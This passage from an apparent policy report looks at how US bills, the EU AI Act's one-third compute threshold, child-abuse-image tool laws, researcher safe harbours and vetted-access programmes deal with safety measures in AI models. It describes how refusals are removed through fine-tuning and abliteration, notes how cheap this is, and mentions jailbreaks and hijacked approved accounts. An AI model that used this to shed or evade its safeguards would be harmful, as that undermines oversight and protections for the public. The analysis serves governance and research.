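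Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that companies that only use others' AI tools would have the lightest duties. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's main sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

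The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, which could include cutting off users. If the final text covered open-weight models, their developers might be able to comply only by not publishing them, though the bill's sponsors may not intend that.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, summarise the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

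Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the change is significant, meaning that it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could still treat an unusual case differently.

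Removing refusals comes nowhere near a third. Training the same model takes roughly the same amount of computing for each token it reads, so the number of tokens is a fair stand-in for computing. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, and a producer fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of examples without refusals. The producer's share of the threshold is:

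10 million ÷ (15 trillion ÷ 3) = 0.000002

The producer would need to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Even the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would be more than 16,000 times too few. Abliteration uses even less computing. Quantization also involves hardly any training, so a redistributor wouldn't become a provider by compressing the file.

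The test works as intended by sparing thousands of small companies that adapt a model to their own documents from duties meant for its developer. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing refusals takes very little computing and greatly changes what a model will answer. An amateur who publishes a model with its refusals removed will usually have no provider's duties under this part of the Act.

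Companies that sell a chatbot built on a modified model are in a different position, because the Act also has rules for AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The original developer keeps its duties too. If its model is powerful enough to count as a serious risk, it has to consider what people could do with the weights after release, which makes testing stripped versions a legal matter as well as a technical one.

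### Models made to produce child abuse images

Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere.

Laws against AI-generated child abuse images can prohibit the images themselves or the tools used to make them. In the United States, federal law already covers many such images, and a bill in the House would explicitly prohibit child pornography made with AI. The bill had not advanced beyond its introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In February 2025, the British government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison.

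A law against tools lets the police act against someone who has the model before they find any images. Whether the law covers a model depends on the word "designed". An image model trained on abuse material clearly fits, but a text model that no longer refuses requests will write almost anything, including abuse stories, even if nobody designed it for that. Its operator could still break other laws by serving customers who ask for that material.

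These laws also restrict safety testers, because producing an illegal image is a crime even if the purpose is to test whether a model can do it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations and developers run such tests legally.

### Protection for researchers

Outside researchers who test hosted models for harmful behaviour often have to break the provider's terms. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to discourage them, citing the many signatories of an open letter on the subject. Researchers told the Office that they feared lawsuits and the loss of accounts they needed for other work.

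*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the March 2024 position paper behind that open letter, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to close their accounts for that research. Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote in the paper that the promise not to sue isn't enough by itself, and the Register quoted that passage when she refused the exemption.

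Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection, mainly for traditional security research. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Such policies are meant to protect, for example, a researcher who finds a way to steal other users' conversations. They may not protect one who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, or one who publishes a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. These findings are more than two years old, and companies can change their policies at any time.

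A company's promise binds only that company. It doesn't stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data turns up in the research, from taking legal action. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing open-weight models, but the results don't necessarily apply to the hosted models most people use.

### Looser safeguards with permission

An authorised unlock removes the contract problem because the developer has agreed to it. It also removes most of the legal doubt about circumvention, since section 1201 applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority. Two companies made such arrangements for cybersecurity in 2026.

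OpenAI opened its programme for vetted security users in February. Individuals could apply by proving their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a user's unsupported claim to be a professional. Approved users get fewer refusals on security work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, spread malware or test systems without the owner's permission.

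Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had held off on a public release of Mythos Preview because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. Anthropic later released a single model under two names with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is the more restricted version, for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is for customers it has approved. Separate names make it easier for a company to know which version its staff are using. They also mean that the public can't judge what the model can do by trying Fable.

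An identity check shows who somebody is, but not what they intend to do. It discourages misuse mainly because the developer can connect a suspicious request to a real person and withdraw access. A dishonest employee of a respectable company could pass the check, and a thief could avoid it by taking over an approved account. Approved accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones because the AI system refuses fewer requests from them.

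Small organisations may struggle to get in. Axios mentions the concern that the new models pose a threat to critical infrastructure operators with few resources, such as a small water company might be. These operators are also less likely than a bank to have security staff who can apply for access and use it well. Other people are left out for different reasons:

- Students and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, although an individual route helps some of them.
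- Some people won't identify themselves, and some live in countries where the company offers no service.
- Lawyers and therapists may have to keep confidential files off a hosted service, whatever its refusal rate.
- Novelists, historians and researchers who study violence get nothing from a programme limited to cybersecurity.

The last group matters most to whether authorised access reduces circumvention. Among the modified models that Lin and colleagues studied, tags for erotic role-play were about eight times as common as tags for offensive cybersecurity. If tags are even a rough guide to demand, a cybersecurity programme can't meet most of it, however well it works.

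No one has measured whether OpenAI's programme reduces demand for jailbroken or modified models among security staff. Seven months after the programme opened, Abliteration.ai began selling a modified model to security testers, so at least one company thought plenty of customers remained. Some of them may be people OpenAI would have turned away, and others may not want a provider to read their work. OpenAI could answer part of the question by comparing how often the same people tried to jailbreak its models before and after it approved them. That would show whether they stopped trying on OpenAI's service, but not whether they had also been running a modified model at home.
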